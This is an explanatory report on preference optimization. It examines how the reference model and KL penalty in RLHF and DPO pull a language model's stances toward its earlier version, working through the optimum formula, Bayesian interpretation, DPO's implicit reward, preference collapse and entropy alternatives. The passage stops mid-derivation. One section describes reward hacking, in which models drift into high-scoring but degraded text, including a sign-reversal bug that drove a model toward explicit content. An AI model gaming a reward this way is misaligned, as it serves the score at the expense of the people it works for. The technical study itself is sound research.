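# How the reference model shapes the values a language model learns in preference optimization

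## Preference optimization and the reference model: the background

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training. A developer collects judgements from people or another AI model about which of two responses is better, then trains the language model to be more likely to produce the kind of response the raters preferred. Most versions also keep the model close to a fixed copy of itself from before this stage, called the reference model. Researchers introduced the reference model to solve engineering problems, but it may also affect the model's values. If the model has to stay close to its earlier version, it could keep the leanings of that version and of the text it learned from, even where the raters preferred something else.

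### How developers make a chat model

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. A model π therefore assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x, and a user who types in the prompt receives one draw from that distribution. Suppose someone asks a model the same contested question a hundred times, and 80 responses support a policy while 20 oppose it. The model has a measurable distribution over stances, meaning the positions its responses take (support, neutral or oppose), rather than a single opinion.

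Training usually has three stages. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, is a well-documented example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-3, which had already learned to predict the next token in a broad collection of internet text. This first stage, called pretraining, gives a model its knowledge and its command of language, but a pretrained model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks.

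Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts.

Preference optimization came last. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team broke each ranking into preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one that a rater marked as better (the chosen response) and one that the rater marked as worse (the rejected response). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model on these pairs. This is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. They then had the SFT model generate responses to about 31,000 prompts and used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is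 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said the model had learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim that it had learned "human values" in general. Even within that group, two contractors agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes a variant in which an AI model supplies the feedback instead of people, and the objective stays much the same.

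### From preference pairs to a reward

To turn comparisons into numbers, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a reward r, and that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1.1, the chance is 75%. The preference odds are the ratio of raters who prefer A to raters who prefer B, in this case 3 to 1, and the reward difference is the natural logarithm of these odds. Training a reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

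Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, point out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce. They add that raters differ from one another, and that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the different types of rater behind the data. A reward difference of 1.1 between A and B could equally mean that every rater leans mildly toward A or that three quarters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. A split of the second kind is quite likely on a moral or political question, and the reward then reduces the disagreement to one number before the reference model plays any part.

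### The KL penalty

A developer could now train the model to maximize the reward and nothing else. With perfect training the result would be a model that gives its single highest-scoring response every time, and minority preferences among the raters would leave no trace, as Raheja and Pochhi note. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty that grows as the trained model's distribution departs from the reference model's. The measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

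KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), summed over all responses y

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over the responses that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Consider a prompt with only two possible responses, A in support of a policy and B against it. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Its reference odds, the ratio of the two probabilities, are 4 to 1 in favour of A. Suppose that training moves the model to an even split. Then

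KL = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223

If the reference model had given B a probability of only 0.01, the penalty for the same even split would have been 1.61. The penalty is largest for responses that the reference model almost never produces.

The RLHF objective puts the two parts together. Training looks for the model π that maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

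where the average runs over prompts and over the model's own responses, and β is the weight of the penalty. A larger β holds the model closer to the reference. To see what β does, let the raters in the example prefer B by 3 to 1, so that B's reward is 1.1 higher than A's. The even split moves 0.3 of the probability from A to B and raises the expected reward by 0.33. With β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.02, and the move is well worth making. With β at 2 it is about 0.45, and the even split scores worse than no change at all, although a smaller shift toward B would still pay.

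Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. The trained model generates a response, both models compute the log-probability of each token, and the estimate is the sum of the differences. The textbooks *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) both describe this calculation, and the former still presents the penalty as a typical part of RLHF.

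### Why researchers added the penalty

The idea predates chat models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained small neural networks to compose melodies and to generate descriptions of molecules. They wanted to improve the melodies with rules of music theory, but such rules capture only part of what makes a tune pleasant, and a network that maximizes an incomplete reward can lose everything else it has learned. So they kept a fixed copy of the pretrained network and penalized departures from it. The penalty was a compromise between hand-written rewards, which they argued "cannot be fully trusted", and data, which may contain biases.

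In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the same penalty to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one test, the reward came from a classifier of positive sentiment, and without the penalty the model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". When the team let the model move further from its initial distribution, the reward rose and the text became less natural. They used the penalty to preserve variety in the output and to keep the model in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because the raters judged only style and the team deliberately relied on the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

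A coding error in the same project reversed the sign of the reward, but a matching reversal in the penalty kept pulling the model toward natural language. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening passage. The penalty had kept the text grammatical, and Ziegler and colleagues remarked that it was not gibberish. One accident with one small model is weak evidence about subtler leanings, but it does show that a strong enough reward can override the reference model on content while the language stays fluent.

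A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured the danger of optimizing too far against a reward model. Researchers trained summarization models under penalties of different strengths and asked people to compare the output with human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, human ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes the same danger by its common name, reward hacking, in which the model drifts into language that scores highly but reads badly.

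### Why the SFT model became the reference

The objective works with any reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained model as the reference, and for their style tasks they first tuned it on a collection of books. The summarization project and InstructGPT each used their own SFT model, and this became the convention.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains the technical reason for using the SFT model as the reference. In the standard procedure, the SFT model generates the responses that raters compare, so the reward model learns from those responses and is most accurate on similar text. Penalizing the trained model for leaving the SFT model's distribution therefore keeps it close to text that the reward model can score accurately. When the SFT model behind a public dataset is unavailable, the paper recommends training a substitute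 to imitate the dataset's chosen responses, so that the reference model still roughly matches the source of the data. The SFT model is also convenient because it is already available and writes usable answers.

The reference can also be an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, observe that practitioners "almost always" anchor to the initial SFT model, and they complain that researchers have studied how to apply the penalty far more than which model to measure it from. Their concern is with capabilities, and they argue that rare but desirable behaviours are hard to train back in once the reference model has lost them. The usual reasons for choosing the SFT model have nothing to do with its stances on contested questions.

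### Methods with and without a reference model

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, and there are now several simpler alternatives. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It scores each response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the reference model. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the trained model. ORPO (2024) also has no reference model, and uses an odds ratio to build the preference signal into supervised fine-tuning.

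SimPO and ORPO are reference-free methods, meaning that their loss, the quantity that training minimizes, does not include a reference model. If the reference model carries old values into new models, these methods should behave differently from methods that use one.

### The claim and its two versions

This report examines a claim about methods whose objective contains a reference model, chiefly RLHF with a KL penalty and DPO. The claim is that the result of training depends on both the raters' preferences and the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model favors a stance, the trained model should then favor it more than the preferences alone would warrant. The reference model's tendency to favor that stance may come partly from SFT and partly from the pretraining data.

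There are two quite different ways in which this could be true. In the first, the reference model is part of the target, the distribution that would be optimal for the objective if training were perfect. The lean is then built into what training aims at, and longer training brings the model closer to a target that contains it. (An exact formula for this optimum exists and makes the dependence easy to inspect.)

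In the second, the SFT model matters only as the starting point. Training changes a model in a limited number of small steps, so whatever the preference data do not touch may stay as it was. A lean could survive this way even if the loss included no reference model. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Meng and colleagues find that an SFT model trained with SimPO, without a KL penalty, still ends up at a low KL divergence from where it began. They attribute this to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the general tendency of large language models to learn new things without forgetting old ones.

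Jaques and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in 2016. Earlier researchers had used pretraining only to give reinforcement learning a good start, and the later training overwrote what the network had learned. Jaques and colleagues included a fixed copy of the pretrained network in the objective to prevent this. Their account suggests that the influence of a starting point can fade with enough training, while the influence of a fixed copy in the objective does not, but it doesn't establish how much training is enough for a modern language model.

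Ordinary training runs cannot separate the effects of the two roles, because the same SFT model fills both. Rafailov and colleagues describe this double use as normal practice, as does *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Separating the effects requires an experiment that changes the model in one role and keeps it fixed in the other.

| Change to the training run | If the reference model shapes the result through the target | If the SFT model matters only as the starting point |
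|---|---|---|
| Different reference model, same starting point | Stances shift toward the new reference model | Stances barely change |
| Different starting point, same reference model | Differences shrink as training continues | Differences persist unless training is long or forceful |
| Larger β, everything else equal | Stances end nearer to the reference model's | Little effect |
| No reference model in the loss, same starting point | The pull toward the old stances weakens | The old stances largely remain |

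Both mechanisms can operate at once, so their relative size is of interest. Mathematics can establish that the target depends on the reference model and how that dependence varies with β, but only experiments can show whether real training comes close enough to the optimum for it to matter. There is no comparable formula for the effect of the starting point, so the evidence has to come from tracking stances through training and from runs without a reference model.

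The SFT model also influences the outcome in other ways, which a careful experiment must hold fixed. In InstructGPT, it generated most of the responses that the contractors compared, and the reward model was initialized from it. If an SFT model rarely writes responses opposing some policy, raters will rarely see them, and the preference data will contain little information about whether raters would have liked them. Reference-free methods trained on the same pairs will also lack this information.

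Released models offer the weakest test of the reference model's influence. An outside researcher can often compare a finished chat model with the pretrained model it was built from and find that they take similar stances. But without knowing the reference model, the value of β and the source of the preference pairs, the researcher cannot tell which mechanism produced the similarity, or whether the raters already agreed with the pretrained model.

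## What the mathematics says the reference model contributes

The RLHF objective has an exact optimum with two factors, the reference model's probabilities and a term that comes from the reward. This optimum is the target of training, but a real training run may stop well short of it.

### The optimum of the RLHF objective

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Training looks for the distribution π that maximizes

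Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where both sums run over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution in a few lines. Dividing the expression by −β turns the maximization into a minimization with the same solution, and the two sums merge:

Σ π(y) · [ ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the other logarithm:

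Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in square brackets summed to one over all responses. They generally don't, so call their sum Z and divide each of them by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now π* is a probability distribution, and the expression to minimize equals KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z. Z depends on the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on π, so training can only reduce the first term. That term is smallest when π equals π*, so π* minimizes the whole expression.

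The target probability of each response is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, proves the same result from the fact that, at the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. This requires r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every response. A response with a higher reward gains probability until the penalty for exceeding its reference probability offsets its reward advantage.

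Zhao also shows that the target approaches the reference model as β grows very large, and that as β approaches zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model gives any probability. If several responses tie for the highest reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model, however small β becomes.

### The reference model as a prior

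Korbak, Perez and Buckley pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possibility before any evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by a number expressing how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the products to obtain the posterior. In RLHF, the possibilities are responses, the reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the number expressing fit, and the target is the posterior.

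In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and the target is the distribution of texts that the reference model would write, given that the text is inoffensive. A developer could in principle sample from this distribution without any training, by drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each one with probability exp(r(y)). This filtering changes how often each kind of response appears, but the reference model still generates every response.

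For other values of β, the evidence term is exp(r(y)) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the evidence counts ten times, as if ten independent observations had each provided it, while the prior still counts once.

The Bayesian reading also separates choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one. The prior helps define the target, while the starting point affects only how close training gets to it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call their proposal preliminary and admit that it gives little guidance on settings such as β. This gap matters because β determines how many times the raters' evidence is counted.

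In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) extends the idea to alignment in general, which he describes as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about human preferences. In standard RLHF, the prior is usually the SFT model instead, and the formula does not distinguish a tendency learned in pretraining from one learned in SFT.

### Two responses and a divided group of raters

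The formula becomes easier to use with only two responses. Dividing the target probability of A by that of B removes Z, and under the Bradley-Terry model the reward difference is the logarithm of the preference odds. The result is

ln(target odds) = ln(reference odds) + (1/β) · ln(preference odds)

In the optimal policy's log-odds between two responses, the reference model's log-odds always have a weight of one and the raters' log-odds have a weight of 1/β, so a smaller β gives the raters more influence relative to the reference model.

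In the earlier example, the reference model favoured A by 4 to 1 and the raters favoured B by 3 to 1. At β = 2, the target odds are 4 · (1/3)^0.5, or about 2.3 to 1, so A makes up 70% of the responses. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power, and A's share falls below 0.01%.

The reference model has more influence when raters are closely divided and it strongly favours one response. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, so the preference odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of A, but the reference model produces A once for every 100 times it produces B. At β = 1, the target odds are 1.5/100, and A gets about 1.5% of responses even though most raters prefer it. At β = 0.1, the target odds are 1.5^10/100, or about 0.58 to 1, and A gets 36.6%. At β = 0.05, A gets 97.1%.

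The table shows A's share of the target for the same reference odds of 1 to 100 and three groups of raters.

| β | 50% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 44.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 36.6% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 97.1% | over 99.9% |

These values of β are realistic. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization, and tried values from 0.05 to 5 in another experiment.

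If 60% of raters prefer A, the two influences balance at β = ln 1.5 / ln 100, or about 0.088. The target favours B above this value and A below it. An even split at β = 0.1 requires about 61% of raters to prefer A. The required share rises to 91% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 1.

When the raters split evenly, the logarithm of the preference odds is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by 1/β. The target odds therefore equal the reference odds at every β, and A stays at 1%. A developer can lower β to give the raters more weight, but this works only where they favor one answer, and it exaggerates their majority, as the 97.1% in the table shows.

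Replacing the reference model partway through training does not remove the original model's influence. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum at β = 0.1, makes the result the new reference model, and trains again with the same rewards and the same β. The second run's target is proportional to the original reference probability multiplied twice by exp(r(y)/0.1), which is exactly the target of a single run at β = 0.05. The original reference odds keep a weight of one, while the weight on the raters' preferences doubles.

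All these numbers depend on the reward model reproducing the raters' odds exactly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a penalty weight of β is equivalent to dividing every reward by β and using a weight of one. Doubling the spread of a reward model's scores therefore has the same effect as halving β, so a published β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

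### Responses the reference model never gives

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the target probability is also zero, whatever the reward, because the formula multiplies the reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward. Giving that response any probability would make the KL penalty infinite. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the reference model puts all its probability on one of two responses, and the target therefore does the same regardless of the raters' preferences.

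Exact zeros are rare in practice. As Zhao notes, neural language models usually give every token some probability, but the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. The practical question is how small a reference probability the raters' preferences can overcome.

The comparison is easier in log-odds, measured in nats. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. At β = 0.1, a 60:40 preference for A adds about 4 nats to A's log-odds, and a 90:10 preference adds about 22. Reference odds of 1 to 100 against A subtract 4.6 nats, slightly more than a 60:40 preference can offset.

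The reference log-odds between two particular long responses can easily exceed 22 nats, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so small differences add up. If two answers have 200 tokens each and the reference model assigns the tokens of one 12% more probability on average, the difference is 0.11 nats per token and 22 nats in total. Length also matters, since every additional token lowers the probability of the whole response.

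Xiao and colleagues looked for such differences in two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two responses and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between them. The first response's share was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. They say the exact cause is unclear, but suggest that differences in the responses' length may explain it.

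This result compares individual responses, so it is easy to read too much into it about values. Two long responses can take the same position and still differ by 30 nats because of their wording and length. Many possible responses express the same stance, so the reference odds between two stances come from adding up the probabilities of all the responses that express each one. If the reward depended only on stance, the two-response formula would hold exactly for these totals. If the reference model supported a policy in 1% of its responses, the raters' preferences would then have to overcome a gap of 4.6 nats, even if any single supporting essay had a probability of e^(−300).

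Rewards also vary within a stance, so the factor for each stance is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference model's responses with that stance. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5, equivalent to a 62:38 preference, multiplies a response's weight by about 148. A few unusually good essays can therefore dominate the average, and a rare stance can gain a lot if the reference model occasionally produces a good essay for it. The target share of a stance depends partly on how well the reference model can write in support of it.

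### Other measures of departure

A natural idea is to replace the KL divergence with a penalty that does not have this effect. Xiao and colleagues considered the whole family of f-divergences, which measure the departure of π from π_ref as

D_f = Σ π_ref(y) · f( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

for some convex function f. The KL divergence is the member of the family with f(u) = u · ln u. They found that the dependence on the reference model remains for the others as well.

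The reason is that an f-divergence looks only at the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's. At the optimum, shifting probability between responses again cannot improve the objective, so r(y) − β · f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must equal the same constant λ for every response that keeps some probability. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · g( (r(y) − λ)/β )

where g is the inverse of f′, the derivative of f. The reward determines how far each response moves relative to its reference probability, and the reference probability remains as a factor. (The version that Xiao and colleagues print omits λ, which makes the probabilities sum to one, but restoring it does not remove the factor.) If two responses have the same reward, g has the same value for both, and their target odds equal their reference odds whatever f is.

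The choice of f changes how far a given reward can move the model from the reference. The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)²/2, makes g linear instead of exponential. In the 60:40 example with reference odds of 1 to 100, A's share is then 1.4% at β = 1, 5.0% at β = 0.1 and 8.9% at β = 0.05, compared with 97.1% under the KL penalty at that last value of β. The same β can be stricter under one penalty than under another, so this comparison doesn't rank the two. But it shows that switching to another f-divergence can leave the reference model with more influence.

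### DPO has the same target

DPO has no reward model and no explicit penalty, and the reference model might seem to play a smaller part in it. But Rafailov and colleagues derived the method from the optimum above. They solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z

The term with Z is unknown and expensive to estimate, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

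P(A beats B) = σ( β · ln(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β · ln(π*(B)/π_ref(B)) )

The raters' choices now depend only on the optimal model and the reference model. DPO puts the model in training, π, in the place of π* and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one preference pair is

−ln σ( β · ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β · ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

The implicit reward is β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Zhao calls the comparison inside the loss "reference-corrected log odds", meaning the trained model's log-odds between the chosen and the rejected response minus the reference model's.

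The 60:40 example shows that the target is the same as under RLHF. With many raters comparing A and B, the average loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A winning is 0.6. The difference in implicit rewards must then be ln 1.5, or 0.405. At β = 0.1, A's log-odds must therefore be 4.05 nats higher than under the reference model. They rise from −4.6 to −0.55, which gives A a probability of 36.6%.

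The raters' preferences therefore determine how far the trained model must shift from the odds set by the reference model. If the reference model already favoured A by 100 to 1, the trained model would still have to shift by the same 4.05 nats, to nearly 5,800 to 1. Likewise, if the trained model begins as a copy of the reference model, every implicit reward is zero at the first step of training and the loss is ln 2 for every pair, however strongly the reference model agrees or disagrees with the raters.

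Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the raters' predicted choices nor the optimal model.

Two methods with the same target can still produce different models. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the known true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, they compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The exact optimum gives the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so the PPO models cannot have reached that optimum.

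The equivalence also assumes that the network can represent the optimal distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines what happens when it cannot. Its example has three responses, unlimited preference data and perfect minimization of the loss, yet DPO can learn either the intended preference or its opposite, depending on how often each pair appears in the data. The example is artificial, and large language models are far more flexible than the model in it, but it shows that unlimited data and perfect training do not guarantee that DPO reaches the RLHF target.

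### What a finite dataset leaves open

The DPO loss constrains the ratio between the probabilities of two responses but not their size. In the 60:40 example at β = 0.1, a model that gives A 36.6% and B 63.4% minimizes the loss. So does a model that gives A 0.37% and B 0.63% and puts the other 99% on responses that no rater has seen. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that each pair supplies only one constraint for two unknown probabilities, so both can fall toward zero without raising the loss. The ratios would fix the whole distribution if comparisons linked every possible response to all the others, but a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

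*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves an extreme version of this. If each response appears in only one pair and each pair has one label, some of the models that minimize the loss put nearly all their probability on responses outside the training set and almost none on the chosen responses. The paper argues that these assumptions are close to reality, since preference datasets usually contain one or a few judgements per pair and models have billions of parameters.

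Something similar happens in actual training, though less dramatically. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses and found that it gradually declined under DPO, so the lost probability must have gone to other responses.

Single labels also weaken the reference model's role within the pairs. If one rater compared A with B and chose A, the recorded preference is 100:0 and its log-odds are infinite. The loss keeps falling as the trained model's odds for A grow, and no finite reference odds can balance this at any β. Zhao likewise notes that the DPO loss can keep pushing the chosen and rejected responses apart when the labels are nearly consistent. The division of influence in the 60:40 example therefore requires conflicting judgements, either on the same pair or on pairs similar enough for the network to treat them alike. Without them, the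 odds keep growing until training ends.

RLHF with a KL penalty leaves less of the trained model's behavior undetermined than DPO does. Developers compute the penalty on responses that the model generates during training, including ones that no rater has judged. The reward model may score these unjudged responses inaccurately, but the target still gives each one a definite probability, proportional to its reference probability times a factor based on its score. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) explains how DPO loses this constraint on unjudged responses. In an idealized form, with the loss averaged over the whole population of responses, DPO splits into a part that follows the preferences and a part that restrains the model. Only the first part needs labels, so a developer could apply the second to many additional responses, but standard DPO applies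 both only to the labelled pairs.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that the loss provides no signal to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the dataset, however low the loss becomes. Probability can still shift to unseen responses, but nothing in the loss directs it toward the better ones.

Researchers disagree about whether DPO can give some probability to responses that have zero probability under the reference model. Xu and colleagues claimed in 2024 that it can, whereas RLHF cannot. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this false and offers a proof that such a response stays at zero if it is outside the dataset. But the proof relies on the learning process, and the loss alone does not exclude these responses. The proof also covers only probabilities of exactly zero, so it does not settle what happens to very improbable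 responses.

For contested questions, the important case is a stance missing from the preference data. Suppose no pair contains a response opposing some policy. Under RLHF, the target share of opposing responses still depends on the reference model's probabilities and the reward model's extrapolation. Under DPO, the finite dataset sets no target for these responses, so their eventual share depends on the initial SFT model and on how the network generalizes from pairs about other things.

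## Whether the reference model's share is a bias or a reasonable prior

In RLHF and DPO, the reference model's probabilities affect the target distribution no matter how carefully a developer measures the raters' preferences. Whether this is a fault depends on what a model should do when raters disagree. If it should give each answer as often as raters prefer it, almost any reference model would skew those proportions. But raters make mistakes, are usually few, and may not resemble the people who will use the model. Another source of information could therefore improve the result, and the reference model is one that developers already have.

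### The argument that it is a bias

Xiao and colleagues argue for preference matching, meaning that a model should reproduce the raters' distribution of preferences. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the model should produce A 60% of the time and B the other 40%. In one of their examples, a restaurant chain is deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu. The right choice may depend on whether customers split 90:10 or 20:80, so a model that misrepresents the split could give costly advice.

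For more than two responses they use the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of Bradley-Terry. The preference-matching distribution is

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), summed over all responses y′

This gives each response the share of raters who would pick it as the best available response. The RLHF target has the same form only if β is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability. In the earlier example, the reference model favoured A by 4 to 1 and the raters favoured B by 3 to 1. At β = 1, the target gives A a probability of 57%, even though only 25% of raters prefer it.

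A mismatch also occurs when the reference model has the same preference as the raters. If both favour B by 3 to 1, the formula counts that preference twice, so the target odds are 9 to 1 and B gets 90% instead of 75%.

Xiao and colleagues assume a reward model that captures the raters' preferences perfectly, so more or better preference data would not remove the bias they describe. They suggest that stopping training early can reduce the bias but not remove it, because the target itself is biased. Early stopping does not seem to reduce the reference model's influence, however, because an ordinary run starts from the reference model and stopping early leaves the result closer to it. It can reduce only the exaggeration of majorities, a separate effect of a small β.

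### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this bias, in which the model practically ignores a minority's preferences. Their main case, described earlier, is a lopsided reference model that makes the target lopsided too. In an appendix, they also apply the term to small values of β. With a neutral reference model and β at 0.1, a response that just over 70% of raters prefer gets more than 99% of the probability.

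Raheja and Pochhi use the same term for a different failure, in which a model trained without a KL penalty ends up giving only the highest-reward response. Without a penalty, or with a very small β, the probability goes to the response that most raters prefer, whereas with a lopsided reference model it goes to the response that model already produced, which may be the one most raters rejected. A stronger penalty therefore prevents the collapse they describe but worsens the effect of a lopsided reference model.

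### Replacing the penalty with entropy

To obtain preference matching, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) · ln π(y)

Training then maximizes the expected reward plus H(π). The derivation of the optimum is the same as for RLHF, with β set to 1 and the reference model removed, and the result is exactly the preference-matching distribution. They prove that no other bonus of this kind works, apart from variants whose extra terms do not affect the optimum. (One reading of SimPO also involves an entropy term.)

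This objective failed when Xiao and colleagues tried it on real models. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each token. Llama-2-7B did better, but in one sample it repeated the word "thank" over and over. They point out that nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless and that the reward model may do a poor job of scoring them. Without a reference model to exclude these strings, an objective that spreads probability widely gives some of it to nonsense.

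Their working version uses the reference model again. Responses whose reference probability is above a threshold get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the usual KL penalty. The reference model still determines which responses count as normal text, but it no longer affects the target among those that do. They admit that their way of using it to judge naturalness is somewhat arbitrary.

To test this version, they generated two responses to each test prompt and compared how the trained model and the reward model divided probability between them. They measured the mismatch by the KL divergence between the two splits, averaged over prompts, where zero is a perfect match. This version reduced the divergence from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These headline figures use different penalty weights, β = 1 for Llama and β = 0.1 for OPT. With the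 weights swapped, the reductions were smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33 on Llama and from 1.17 to 0.89 on OPT.

The remaining mismatch is large. A model would score 1.57 if it always chose one of two responses and the reward model gave that response a share of only 21%. The Llama run with the headline result also had side effects. Average response length rose from 108 to 254, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, although the method is supposed to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model may have concentrated on responses above the threshold. Their measure compares individual responses, whose probabilities depend heavily on length and wording, so the experiment does not show whether the model's stances moved closer to the raters'.

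Preference matching also has a conceptual problem, because entropy is measured over texts rather than positions. Suppose every fluent response to a question has the same reward, and three times as many of them support a policy as oppose it. Raters would split evenly between any supporting response and any opposing one, but the preference-matching target gives each of these responses the same probability, so 75% of the model's responses would support the policy. Treating all texts equally is therefore also a prior, and it favors positions that can be worded in more ways.

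Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe a related weakness of reward models in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to preference optimization. Adding near-copies of an answer to the pool of responses can change the rewards, and therefore the total probability that the trained model gives to that answer.

### Separating the reference model's pull from the sharpening of majorities

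Lowering β weakens the reference model's influence relative to the raters' but exaggerates the raters' majorities. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) focuses on the exaggeration. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. At β = 0.1, the target raises those odds to the tenth power, which is over a million to one, so 99.9999% of responses are A. Slocum and colleagues say developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100.

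A single β controls both effects because the KL divergence combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

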